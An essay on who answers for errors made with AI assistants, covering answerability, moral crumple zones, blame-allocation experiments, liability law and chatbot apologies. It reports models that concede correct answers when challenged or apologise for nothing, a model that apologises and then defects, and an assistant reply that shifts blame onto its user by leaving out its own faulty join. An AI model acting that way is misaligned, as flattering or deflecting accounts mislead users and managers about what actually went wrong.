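People can be answerable even if their contribution was small. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has put on tyres that save fuel but grip less well. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker duty to respond, but Kiener thinks a person either is answerable or isn't.

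Nobody has time to question every engineer, tester and designer who worked on an assistant, but singling out one of them would be arbitrary.

Critics can say that Kiener has only changed the subject, because people who worry about a responsibility gap want to know whom to blame. Kiener replies that the critics need to explain why blame is still necessary once everyone involved gives a proper account. He doesn't rule blame out, since an account may reveal that somebody was careless. His reply is fairly convincing for the survey report, where the manager mainly wants to know what happened and whether it will happen again. It is less convincing when someone has died, because the family may want more than an explanation.

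### Taking responsibility by saying so

In 2022, before he developed the idea of abundance, Kiener accepted for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and proposed a way to fill them. He argued that people involved in developing or using an AI system can become answerable for the harm it caused if they declare that they are.

He compares this to a promise. Saying "I promise" creates a new obligation, which the other person can insist on or waive. People who suffer harm have a similar interest in having someone who owes them an explanation, and only someone who was involved can meet it. If a stranger claimed responsibility for the accident, the victims might find it insulting, or suspect that the stranger wanted to protect somebody else.

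However, people can't become blameworthy just by saying that they are, because blame requires actual fault, such as carelessness. If the assistant wrote "Blame me, not the person who sent the report", the employee would be just as much at fault for skipping the check.

Kiener's later view answers the objection that responsibility can't appear out of nowhere. If many people are already answerable, volunteering only gives everyone else permission to turn to the volunteer, which makes the choice of that person less arbitrary. When the employee tells the manager "I'll answer for this", the manager no longer has to track down engineers at two other companies.

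People may not volunteer to be answerable, so Kiener suggests that certain roles could require it, as medical journals already do of their authors.

### Could an assistant take responsibility?

Suppose the assistant writes, "I take full responsibility for the double count." Kiener's argument is about people, but it gives some idea of what would have to be true for this sentence to work.

Kiener thinks taking responsibility is more valuable the closer someone was to the outcome and the more they contributed. The assistant wrote the join, so nobody was closer to it. His account of answerability doesn't require the assistant to be at fault or to feel guilty. The assistant can do much of what an answerable person has to do, such as explaining the error and suggesting a check for next time.

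Kiener distinguishes between wanting an explanation and wanting someone to be obliged to give one. An AI assistant can provide an explanation, but it is doubtful that an assistant can owe anyone anything.

Kiener also says that answering for an action means giving one's reasons for it, whereas an eyewitness only reports what happened. The assistant can report that the join matched rows by customer number. But whether the assistant had reasons for writing the join that way, or only produces plausible ones afterwards, is as disputed as whether it has intentions.

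In practice, a manager who reads that the assistant takes full responsibility may also fail to ask why nobody compared the totals or why the program gave no warning.

An assistant that accepts responsibility for an error can commit the company that deploys it, if the company has announced that it will investigate and correct any such error. A salesperson's "we'll replace it" commits the shop in much the same way. Someone who wants assistants to take responsibility could propose this arrangement, but the company would be taking responsibility, with the assistant speaking for it.

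An assistant that says "I take full responsibility" without that backing is promising something that probably nobody will deliver. If it says "The double count came from the join I wrote", the manager still gets the information, and the employee and the deployer remain responsible for their own parts.

### The moral crumple zone

Even when many people are responsible, one person may get nearly all the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure largely outside their control, which protects the technology's reputation.

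One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Another tried to correct this, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, even though that was the right thing to do.

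The official investigation listed the pilots' actions, their training, the sensors and the feedback from the system among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that control had moved to the automation while responsibility had stayed with the pilots, though she doesn't deny that they made mistakes. Automation also makes it harder for people to take over, because they lose practice and become less attentive when a machine does most of the flying.

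She sees the same pattern in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in March 2018. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

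Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that these accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients said they felt pain.

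Although the employee in the survey example is the nearest human and their name is on a report they didn't write, they had much more control than the pilots of Flight 447. The check was easy, and they weren't rushing through an emergency. An employee who has to approve 200 AI-written reports a day would be a better example of a crumple zone. They can't review the reports properly, so their approval mainly settles in advance who will get the blame.

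An assistant can shift blame for its own mistake onto its user by leaving out its part in the work. "You sent the report without checking the total" is true, but a manager who reads only that sentence won't learn that the assistant got the total wrong.

### A human and an AI on the same team

Elish's cases show that people sometimes blame the nearest human too much, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common this is. Experiments can test whether people tend to do this without any particular reason.

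Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four vignette experiments with a total of 1,801 people. Participants read about a team of two that processes bank loans. The team consisted of either two people or a person and an AI system. The bank then discovers that the team has made a mistake, but the story doesn't say which member caused it. Participants divided the responsibility by moving a slider between the two members. These are the average scores for the person, out of 100:

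| Mistake | Person judged | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating against applicants (first experiment) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsifying clients' finances | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Assigning the wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Lending more than clients could repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminating against applicants (fourth experiment) | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
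| Discriminating against applicants (fourth experiment) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The person got 7 to 13 points more when the partner was an AI. This was true for both minor and serious mistakes, and even when participants imagined themselves on the team.

People usually prefer to pass responsibility on, so it is surprising that they took more of it when their partner was an AI. They didn't take on much, though. With a colleague, participants gave themselves clearly less than half in two of the three comparisons and slightly less than half in the other. With an AI, they gave themselves between 48 and 59 points. People judging themselves therefore mostly stopped favouring themselves when the partner was an AI.

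Nyilasy and colleagues think the explanation is autonomy, meaning how free each team member is to act independently. In the second experiment, participants saw the employee as having a larger share of the autonomy when the partner was an AI. These ratings accounted for less than half of the effect (5.3 of 12.2 points). The third experiment tested whether working with an AI threatened people's sense of their own worth, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility. In the fourth, participants rated how much of a mind the partner had, for example whether it could make plans or tell right from wrong. They rated the AI lower than a colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility either.

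On this account, people excuse the AI because they assume it works within limits set by others, not because they think it is stupid. They therefore hold responsible the person who could have questioned or overruled it. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, on similar sliders, so some may have made the second answer fit the first.

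The slider also made participants divide responsibility between the person and the AI, so giving more to one meant giving less to the other. They could not assign any to the bank or to the company that made the AI. The results may therefore mean that people blame an AI less than they would blame a colleague, not that they blame the person more. Answers varied much more when the partner was an AI, so the averages also hide considerable disagreement. The experiments were all about bank loans, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them.

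### The same act by a person and by an AI

In the hacking story that Carro and Lagnado used, readers know exactly who did what. The researchers later recruited another 160 people and swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. These are the separate blame scores for each party, out of 100, in the original and swapped stories:

| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
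|---|---|---|
| The person orders the hacking and the AI does it | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the person does it | 86.5 | 57.2 |
| The person asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI asks for money and the person chooses to hack | 93.8 | 25.3 |

When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more than the AI, whichever role the person had. When one party only asked for money and the other chose to hack, participants mostly blamed the one who chose to hack, even when that was the AI.

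People still judged a person more harshly than an AI that did the same thing. They gave the person 93.8 points for choosing to hack and the AI 73.7. They gave the person 49.7 for asking for money, which is innocent in itself, and the AI about half that. Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy also explains part of this. A person can refuse a criminal order, so obeying it looks like a free choice, whereas an AI may seem to be acting under human control.

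Blame also depended on how the AI was described. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described it as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had done nothing different. People might therefore blame a user somewhat less if the assistant writes "the language model planned the analysis and the spreadsheet tool ran it" instead of "I did the analysis". Nobody has tested this with ordinary office work.

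The survey example is closest to the third story in the table, because the employee asked for an analysis and the assistant chose the method. If the results carry over, people who know all the details would blame the assistant more than the employee for the join. The employee is separately responsible for the skipped check.

### When the AI cannot be at fault

People may blame an AI system, but a court can't make it pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested how people reassign that blame. Each of 199 mock jurors in the United States judged two accidents from a set of four, which included an AI system deleting a company's data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again without the AI.

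About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. One gave it most of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Jurors' general views about how humanlike AI systems are had little to do with how much fault they assigned. This fits the finding by Nyilasy and colleagues that perceived mind doesn't explain much.

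Three jurors gave identical answers at first in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they disagreed about what to do with the AI's 15%:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror gave the AI's whole share of responsibility to the deployer, and another divided it roughly in proportion to the other parties' shares. The last juror raised the victim's and the user's shares and lowered the deployer's, although there were no new facts.

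A larger share of the fault can cost a victim money. If an injury is worth $100,000 and the law deducts the victim's share of the fault, a victim who is 10% at fault can recover $90,000, while one who is 25% at fault can recover $75,000.

How often jurors unfairly shift an AI's blame to the victim or the user depends on where one thinks that blame should go when the AI is taken off the list. If the deployer should absorb all of it, as an employer does for an employee, jurors gave some of it to the victim or the user instead in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the victim or the user got too much in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The second figure is better evidence of unfair blame-shifting, since a proportional increase is roughly what one would expect if the AI dropped out. Even some of that 27% could be jurors changing their minds, because no group answered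 twice with the AI still on the list.

A user who tells a manager "The AI did it" may be making a mistake if the manager believes that an AI can't be responsible for anything. The manager then has to assign the AI's share of the responsibility to someone else, and the user is the most obvious choice.

### Why the results differ

At first sight, these experiments contradict each other. People gave more responsibility to a person paired with an AI, but they blamed the AI more than the user when it chose to commit a crime. Much of this comes from differences in design:

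| Experiment | What participants knew | Who could get the blame | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | The team made a mistake, but not who caused it | The person and the partner | One slider between the two |
| Carro and Lagnado, swapped roles | Exactly what each party did | The person and the AI | A separate score for each |
| *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* | What happened and how each party contributed | Victim, deployer, user and at first the AI | Shares adding up to 100% |

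The most important difference is probably how much participants knew. Without details, people seem to assume that the human was in charge, but many change their view when they learn that the AI chose the harmful method. This is a good reason for an assistant to say specifically what it did, because people are likely to blame the user for an unexplained error.

How responsible people hold the user also depends on who else they can blame. Adding the developer to the hacking story lowered people's ratings for the user, so participants in the loan experiments might have held the user much less responsible if they could also have blamed the company that sold the AI.

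Responsibility can also depend on the AI's role and the outcome. In 2023, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy published an experiment about car warning systems, which only advise the driver. People held a warning system partly responsible if it used AI but not if it was purely mechanical, though they regarded both as tools. They gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver failed to. Under the credit–blame asymmetry, users get more blame than credit. If both results hold for office work, the assistant would share the praise for the comparison, while the employee would take most of the criticism for the join.

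All of these experiments used invented stories, and none had people finish a real task with an assistant and then discover an error. Someone who has spent an afternoon correcting an assistant's mistakes may blame it more readily than someone reading a story. Carro and Lagnado mention earlier research on everyday collaboration in which people tended to hold the AI more responsible. Research on health care found similar judgments for people and AI, and people blamed a robot in a story about farming less than a person who made the same decision. Participants also had nothing to lose, whereas someone who admits responsibility in a real office can lose a promotion, so people might accept less of it there than they do in an experiment.

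If autonomy matters as much as these researchers think, judgments about responsibility could change as agents do more on their own. Nyilasy and colleagues expect that people might shift responsibility towards an AI with broad authority to make decisions. An assistant's wording could have a similar effect. "I decided to match the rows by customer number" makes it sound more independent than "Following your instructions, I matched the rows". If the employee never gave such an instruction, the second version is false and could make the employee look more responsible than they were.

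### The law's answer

Courts and legislatures can decide who pays without deciding whether an assistant is autonomous. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced fare after booking. Moffatt booked a flight, then learned from the airline's employees that the chatbot was wrong.

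Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that a chatbot, though interactive, is still part of the company's website, and held Air Canada liable for the wrong information.

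The case is about a company's chatbot misinforming a customer, so it doesn't settle how the employee and the deployer should divide responsibility for a survey report. But it means a deployer can't count on escaping liability by having its assistant say "I take full responsibility".

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, sets a broader rule. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that it was foreseeable, and they can argue that someone else was partly at fault.

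The rule denies the same excuse to people who use AI and those who develop it. Neither the survey company nor the deployer could use it against a customer who sued over the wrong figures. This is closer to Kiener's abundance of responsibility than to Matthias's responsibility gap, because several people and companies may be responsible, and a court then has to divide the fault among them.

According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Colorado adopted a law in 2026 that covers discrimination claims over important decisions, such as those that automated systems heavily influence. Courts hearing these claims must divide the fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove that the company was negligent.

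American law could also treat an AI system like an employee and add its share of the fault to the deployer's. In one Pennsylvania case about a human employee, a jury put 19% of the fault on the employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% was enough to make the employer liable for all the damages the victim could recover. If courts did the same with AI, any blame jurors put on an assistant would count against its deployer, and less of it would end up with the user.

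## Apologising and accepting fault

The employee has just forwarded the manager's question about the 250 extra people, and the assistant has to reply, whoever bears the consequences of the double count. The reply will probably begin with "I'm sorry", but an apology combines several statements, and an assistant can truthfully make only some of them.

### The parts of an apology

Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, distinguishes apologies from excuses, justifications and denials. Someone who apologises admits that they did something, that it was wrong and that they are responsible for it. They often also express regret or sympathy and say how they will improve. Someone who makes an excuse rejects the responsibility ("I did it, but my boss told me to"). Someone who offers a justification says that the act was right, and someone who denies it says that they never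 did it.

Applied to the survey report, with the repair added, the parts look like this:

| Part | Example | Can an assistant say it truthfully? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the error | "The report counts 250 customers twice." | Yes, if it has looked |
| Admitting a causal part | "The join I wrote caused this." | Yes, if the join did cause it |
| Accepting blame | "This is my fault and I deserve the criticism." | Doubtful, since it may not be something anyone can fairly blame |
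| Expressing regret | "I feel terrible about this." | It can't show that it has the feeling |
| Repairing | "I've corrected the table and the total is now 1,000." | Yes, if it has done so |
| Promising change | "I'll always check the total from now on." | Only if something will make it happen |

The phrase "I take responsibility" can mean either admitting that one caused a harm or accepting blame for it. The review *AI Apology* (2024) uses it for a system that acknowledges that its actions caused the harm. The assistant can take responsibility for the join in that sense, but a manager who reads the phrase may expect somebody to bear the consequences.

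"Sorry" is ambiguous too. Kureha points out that "I am sorry that you had a bad day" expresses sympathy and isn't an apology. "Sorry about the trouble with your manager" is a polite convention that few people would take as a report of the assistant's feelings. "I feel terrible" is harder to excuse, because it describes a feeling the user can't check.

The assistant can fix only what it has access to. It can correct the script and rewrite the report, but it can't change the fact that the manager believed the wrong number for a week.

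### Promises without a memory

"It won't happen again" is the part of an apology most likely to be false. An assistant that keeps no memory between sessions will have no record of the renewed contracts when it starts next year's survey report, and the same model could easily write the same faulty join.

The assistant can still make smaller promises that it can keep within the conversation, such as "I'll count customers in the other tables too." It can also add a line to the script that stops the analysis if the number of people differs from the number in the survey file. It can then truthfully say, "I won't remember this next time, so I've put the check in the script." The check protects the employee even if they switch to another assistant.

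An assistant with memory could keep the promise by saving a note about the contracts, but some evidence suggests that models don't reliably act on their apologies. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got no penalty and the other got 10.

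The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had supposedly ended and let each decide whether to apologise. The copies saw each other's messages, then chose their next moves. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other player had exploited it, then defected even when the other player cooperated.

In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also take on part of the other player's penalty. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro defected alone and then took on part of the penalty, both players cooperated in the next round. This did not happen when Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3 did the same. The game is very different from office work, but the results give users little reason to think a model's apology predicts what it will do.

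According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), research on robots has found that trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust. Apologies and promises also lose their effect as failures accumulate.

### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots can produce the words of an apology but can't apologise. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot wrote that it was "really sorry to hear that" and wanted to help make things right, but it had to ask what the topic had been.

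Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the most serious kind. Smith lists twelve features, including an accurate account of the facts, the standing to accept blame, and a commitment to resist later temptations to do the same thing. A recorded message that apologises for keeping callers on hold has almost none of them, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot does no better. But Smith offers his list as an ideal, and many human apologies fall short of it, so they give two further arguments.

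An apology is an act, like an umpire's call, and the speaker needs the right standing to perform it. It also requires beliefs about oneself. People who hear someone say "I am angry" conclude that the speaker is angry, not that they themselves are. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot uses "I" only because its training text was full of it, and that repeating other people's "I" doesn't produce beliefs about oneself.

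The other argument is moral. People who accept an apology treat the other party as accountable and able to make a credible commitment. Magnus and colleagues say that chatbots can't make plans or cultivate long-term relationships, and that many keep nothing once the user closes the window. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis, which in a person might be polite but wouldn't be sincere.

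Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws a similar conclusion from the work of Jürgen Habermas. People show they are sincere by acting in line with the feelings they profess, but Monti holds that a chatbot has no inner states for its actions to match.

Some of this is already dated. Many assistants now have memory, and agents make plans and follow them for hours. Developers could also train a model not to apologise for everything. A coding agent can tell from a log which changes it made and which the user made, so it can accurately say "I made this change." The argument that an apology needs someone who can be held accountable is much harder to answer, and better software may not resolve it.

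Defenders of chatbot apologies still have three replies, the best of which is that an assistant doesn't need moral agency to admit that it helped cause a mistake. "The join I wrote counted 250 people twice" is a factual claim that can be true whatever the assistant is. Magnus and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that users can sensibly treat a chatbot's factual claims as if a person had made them. They compare this to using Orion's belt to find a star, which works even though there is no hunter in the sky. They argue that pretending a chatbot has apologised is less useful, because the pretence is only about the chatbot and doesn't point to anything else in the world.

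They allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. Users could then tell from its apologies whether it had made a mistake and how serious it was.

A second reply is that an apology can help the listener. The employee has had an embarrassing morning, and a kind word may help whether or not there is any regret behind it. This is a fair reason to be polite, but it doesn't justify saying "I feel terrible", which the employee doesn't need to hear.

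The third is that an assistant can apologise on behalf of the deployer. The deployer has the standing that Smith requires because it can refund the customer and fix the product. As with accepting responsibility, the apology works only if the deployer backs it.

### Does the apology let people off?

Kureha argues that current robots can't be responsible for what they do, so the people who built or run them are. He worries that if the robot apologises in their place, listeners may blame the robot, and its makers may miss the chance to admit a fault and correct it. A child hurt by a robot that apologises and promises to improve might trust it again although nobody has repaired it.

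His example of a proper apology is Microsoft's response after malicious users got its chatbot Tay to spread hate speech in 2016. Microsoft, not Tay, apologised and admitted that it had not prepared the system well enough for such an attack.

Kureha doubts that people treat an apologetic robot like a character in a film, without ever really believing it is responsible, because studies have found that people do assign robots some responsibility when asked. Sending the developers an error report along with the apology wouldn't solve the problem, since the listener can't tell whether anyone acted on it.

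Even so, Kureha doesn't want to ban robot apologies. Erica, a Japanese android, says sorry when it fails to catch what someone said. Its makers have done nothing seriously wrong, so blaming the android does little harm. People also apologise when they needn't, and some businesses in Japan rent out people to apologise for others. Kureha concludes that whether a robot apology is acceptable depends on how badly the people behind the machine have behaved and how far listeners hold the machine responsible. He adds that needless apology may be a bad human habit to copy.

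By this standard, "sorry" is harmless when an assistant misreads a date and corrects it a minute later. The double count is more serious, because it reached a manager and because the deployer could have built a warning into the program. If the conversation ends with an apology, the program might not change. But Kureha assumes that no human apologises alongside the machine, and an assistant can easily avoid replacing a human by telling the employee how to report the missing warning.

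### Rote, explanatory and empathic apologies

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested which apologies people prefer from a chatbot. In this preregistered experiment, 162 people recruited online read conversations in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot in an error. They saw two apologies at a time and chose one. The chatbot always fixed the error in the same way, so only the apology differed. After giving the wrong time for a booking, for example, it used one of these:

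| Type | Wording |
|---|---|
| Rote | "I'm sorry." |
| Explanatory | "I'm sorry. It looks like I didn't account for the time zone difference […]" |
| Empathic | "I'm so sorry. I realize this mix-up might have caused some confusion […]" |

In the other two conversations, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who likes solving problems, and invented a reference for her research. The best apology depended on the error:

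| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory beat empathic, and both beat rote |
| Biased career advice | Empathic beat both others, with no clear difference between explanatory and rote |
| Invented reference | No clear preference |

Across all three errors, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones and liked rote ones least. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. Those who chose the rote version mostly liked that it was short.

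The explanation did badly in the career conversation because the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data, which some participants saw as an excuse. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should explain what happened without excusing it and should acknowledge the harm. Some also found the empathic apology patronising or grovelling.

Participants' lack of a preference when the chatbot invented a reference is harder to interpret. They took that error seriously and were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer than after the wrong booking time. One called it "a bizarre and difficult mistake to make". Perhaps no wording helps much when the user no longer trusts anything else the chatbot has written.

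People who enjoy chatting with AI tended to prefer empathic apologies, while those who want to understand and control a chatbot tended to prefer explanations. Surprisingly, people who saw less of a mind in chatbots were more likely to choose an empathic apology.

Ashktorab and colleagues also asked participants how much control chatbots have over what they do, and how responsible they are for it. The average rating was low, at 2.5 out of 7. In their comments, about 39% described chatbots as code that only does what it is programmed to do, and 31% pointed to the developers or users behind them. This slightly eases Kureha's worry, though people may react differently to an apology in the middle of a task. The researchers didn't test whether an apology should name the code, the programmer or the company, but they suggest that people could respond differently to each.

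The double count most resembles the wrong booking time, so an explanation is probably the best choice. Earlier research on robots supports this. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that specific explanations repaired trust better than generic admissions, and that these explanations worked even better with an apology.

But the participants were judging somebody else's conversation, and they always had to choose an apology. Some complained of unnecessary detail, and Ashktorab and colleagues think participants might sometimes have preferred a correction with no apology. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, whereas a real assistant has to work out what went wrong and may give a plausible cause instead of the true one.

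### Blaming the engineers, the tools or the user

An earlier experiment compared accepting fault with passing it on. Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, had 37 people, most of them young women, order goods from five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant confused two words that sound the same, such as a bow for the hair and a bow for archery. It then corrected the order and gave one of five replies, which participants rated for likeability from 1 to 5:

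| Reply | How it went on | Likeability |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, accepts fault | "I confused the items" | 4.26 |
| Casual, accepts fault | The same, with a joke about preferring ones and zeros | 3.68 |
| Serious, blames others | The engineering team "must have made an error" | 3.60 |
| Casual, blames others | The same, with a joke about the team working behind its back | 3.49 |
| No apology | "Let's try that again" | 3.81 |

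People liked the serious assistant that accepted fault better than any of the others. They also thought it was more intelligent than the three that joked or blamed the engineers. Participants were less willing to reuse the assistant that blamed the engineers in a serious tone (rated 3.24) than the one that just tried again without apologising (3.81).

The sample was small, and the assistants that blamed the engineers were also guessing. A participant who had just watched an assistant confuse two kinds of bow had little reason to believe that a bad software update was the cause, so the result doesn't show that people dislike hearing about a real outside cause. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. Ashktorab and colleagues cite another experiment in which humanlike agents did better by accepting fault and machine-like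 ones did better by pointing to the circumstances.

Users usually react badly to being blamed. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) report in *Who is responsible?* that people preferred robots that blamed themselves to robots that blamed the person or the team. They also see a danger in designing for such preferences. In one study, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices, so an assistant that always apologises could reinforce an old stereotype about women.

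*AI Apology* also reports that blaming the user repairs trust poorly, but cites an experiment in which this made people less likely to trust the system too much. Most of these studies count a response to an error as successful if people like or trust the machine more afterwards. That is the wrong goal for the survey report, because the employee already trusted the assistant enough to skip a one-minute check. A reply that leaves them slightly warier and tells them what to compare next time may do more good, even if it gets lower ratings.

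More recent evidence on apologies has the same weakness. In a study of students' chats, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that apologies by ChatGPT predicted continued engagement better than anything else the researchers coded. The apologies may have kept students going, but ChatGPT often apologises after a user points out an error, and students who do that may be the ones who would have carried on anyway.

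### Accepting blame for nothing

Assistants can also make the opposite mistake and accept fault because the user is annoyed. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, at one of three strengths, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". A language model labelled the 32,340 replies, and its labels matched a human expert's 97% of the time on whether a reply contained an apology.

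The models apologised in 33% of replies. They kept their original claim in 59% of the replies with an apology and 68% of those without one, so an apology was only a weak sign that a model had changed its answer. They apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, although the strong ones contained no better arguments.

About 96% of the answers to factual questions had been correct, so an apology for one of them was nearly always undeserved. The other questions asked for explanations or advice and had no single right answer, so the overall share of undeserved apologies is unknown. Some apologies may also have been just politeness. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to small ones several years old. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while the smallest DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

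Newer models can apologise needlessly even when nobody complains. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 apologised after rounds in which both players had cooperated.

Suppose the manager also complains that the survey never asked people how long they had been customers. The employee, who wrote the survey before opening the assistant, types, "Why didn't you put that question in?" If the assistant replied, "You're right, I apologise, I should have included it," that would calm things down, but the log would record a fault the assistant didn't commit. If the employee believed the apology, they might leave the question out again next year.

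The assistant could instead write: "The survey was finished before we started, so I didn't choose the questions. I can draft one about length of custom for next time." This corrects the record without scolding anyone. Ashktorab and colleagues note that people who apologise often negotiate over what went wrong, and that chatbots skip this step by agreeing to everything. If the assistant isn't sure whether it made the error, it can say so and check.

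Some angry complaints are fair, though. If the employee writes, "You should have compared the totals yourself", they have a point, because the assistant had both files and could have compared them.

### Three replies to the double count

The assistant could answer the manager's question about the 250 extra people by grovelling:

> I'm so sorry! This is completely my fault and I feel terrible about it. I take full responsibility and promise it will never happen again.

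It could deflect:

> The contract list contains duplicate customers, and you sent the report without checking the total.

Or it could be specific:

> Sorry, I counted 250 customers twice. They had renewed, so the contract list has two rows for each of them, and the join I wrote kept both. Overall satisfaction is 61%, not 68.8%, and the gap between older and newer customers is 18 points, not 28. I've corrected the report, and the script now stops if the number of people doesn't match the survey file.

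| Part | Grovelling | Deflecting | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the error | Missing | Misleading: the list is correct and has one row per contract | The double count, with the wrong and right figures |
| Causal part | Claims all of it, including the skipped check | Leaves out the join | The join |
| Blame | Accepts all of it | Puts it on the list and the employee | Assigns none |
| Regret | Claims a feeling | None | One "sorry" |
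| Repair | None | None | Corrected report |
| Change | A promise it may be unable to keep | None | A check in the script |

The grovelling reply sounds the most responsible but gives the employee nothing to tell the manager. The deflecting reply is half true, which makes it more harmful, because an employee who feels guilty about the skipped check may not ask where the extra rows came from.

The specific reply doesn't mention the skipped check, which the employee already knows about. If they ask how the error got through, the assistant should say that neither of them compared the totals. The last sentence is true only if the assistant has changed the report and the script. For an email to the manager, the assistant should offer a version that says "the AI assistant" instead of "I".

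## Whether an assistant's account of its own part is accurate

The employee can pass the assistant's specific reply about the double count on to the manager, so it should be true. The assistant wrote that its join kept two rows for each customer who had renewed, and the employee can confirm this by opening the script. If the assistant had added "I assumed the list had one row per customer", the employee would have no file to check that against.

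### Records and explanations

An assistant can describe its own work by drawing on records or by explaining itself afterwards. The records are the conversation, the edits and the tool log, which lists the commands the assistant ran and their results. An explanation is new text that the model writes when somebody asks why it did something.

The model writes an explanation the way it writes any other answer, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. If it wrote down its reasoning before the join and that text is still available, it can refer back to that reasoning. Otherwise it has to work out why anyone would write such a join, much as the employee would. This mistake usually comes from wrongly assuming one row per customer, so a model would probably offer that explanation whether or not it was the real one. Even if models have some access to their own workings, the user can't tell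 from the wording whether a particular explanation used that access.

| Statement | Source | How the employee could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I matched the tables by customer number." | Record | Read the script |
| "The result had 1,250 rows." | Record | Run the script again |
| "I didn't compare the total with the survey file." | Record | Look for a comparison in the log |
| "I assumed each customer had one contract." | Explanation | Only from reasoning written at the time |
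| "I was rushing to finish." | Explanation | No way to check |

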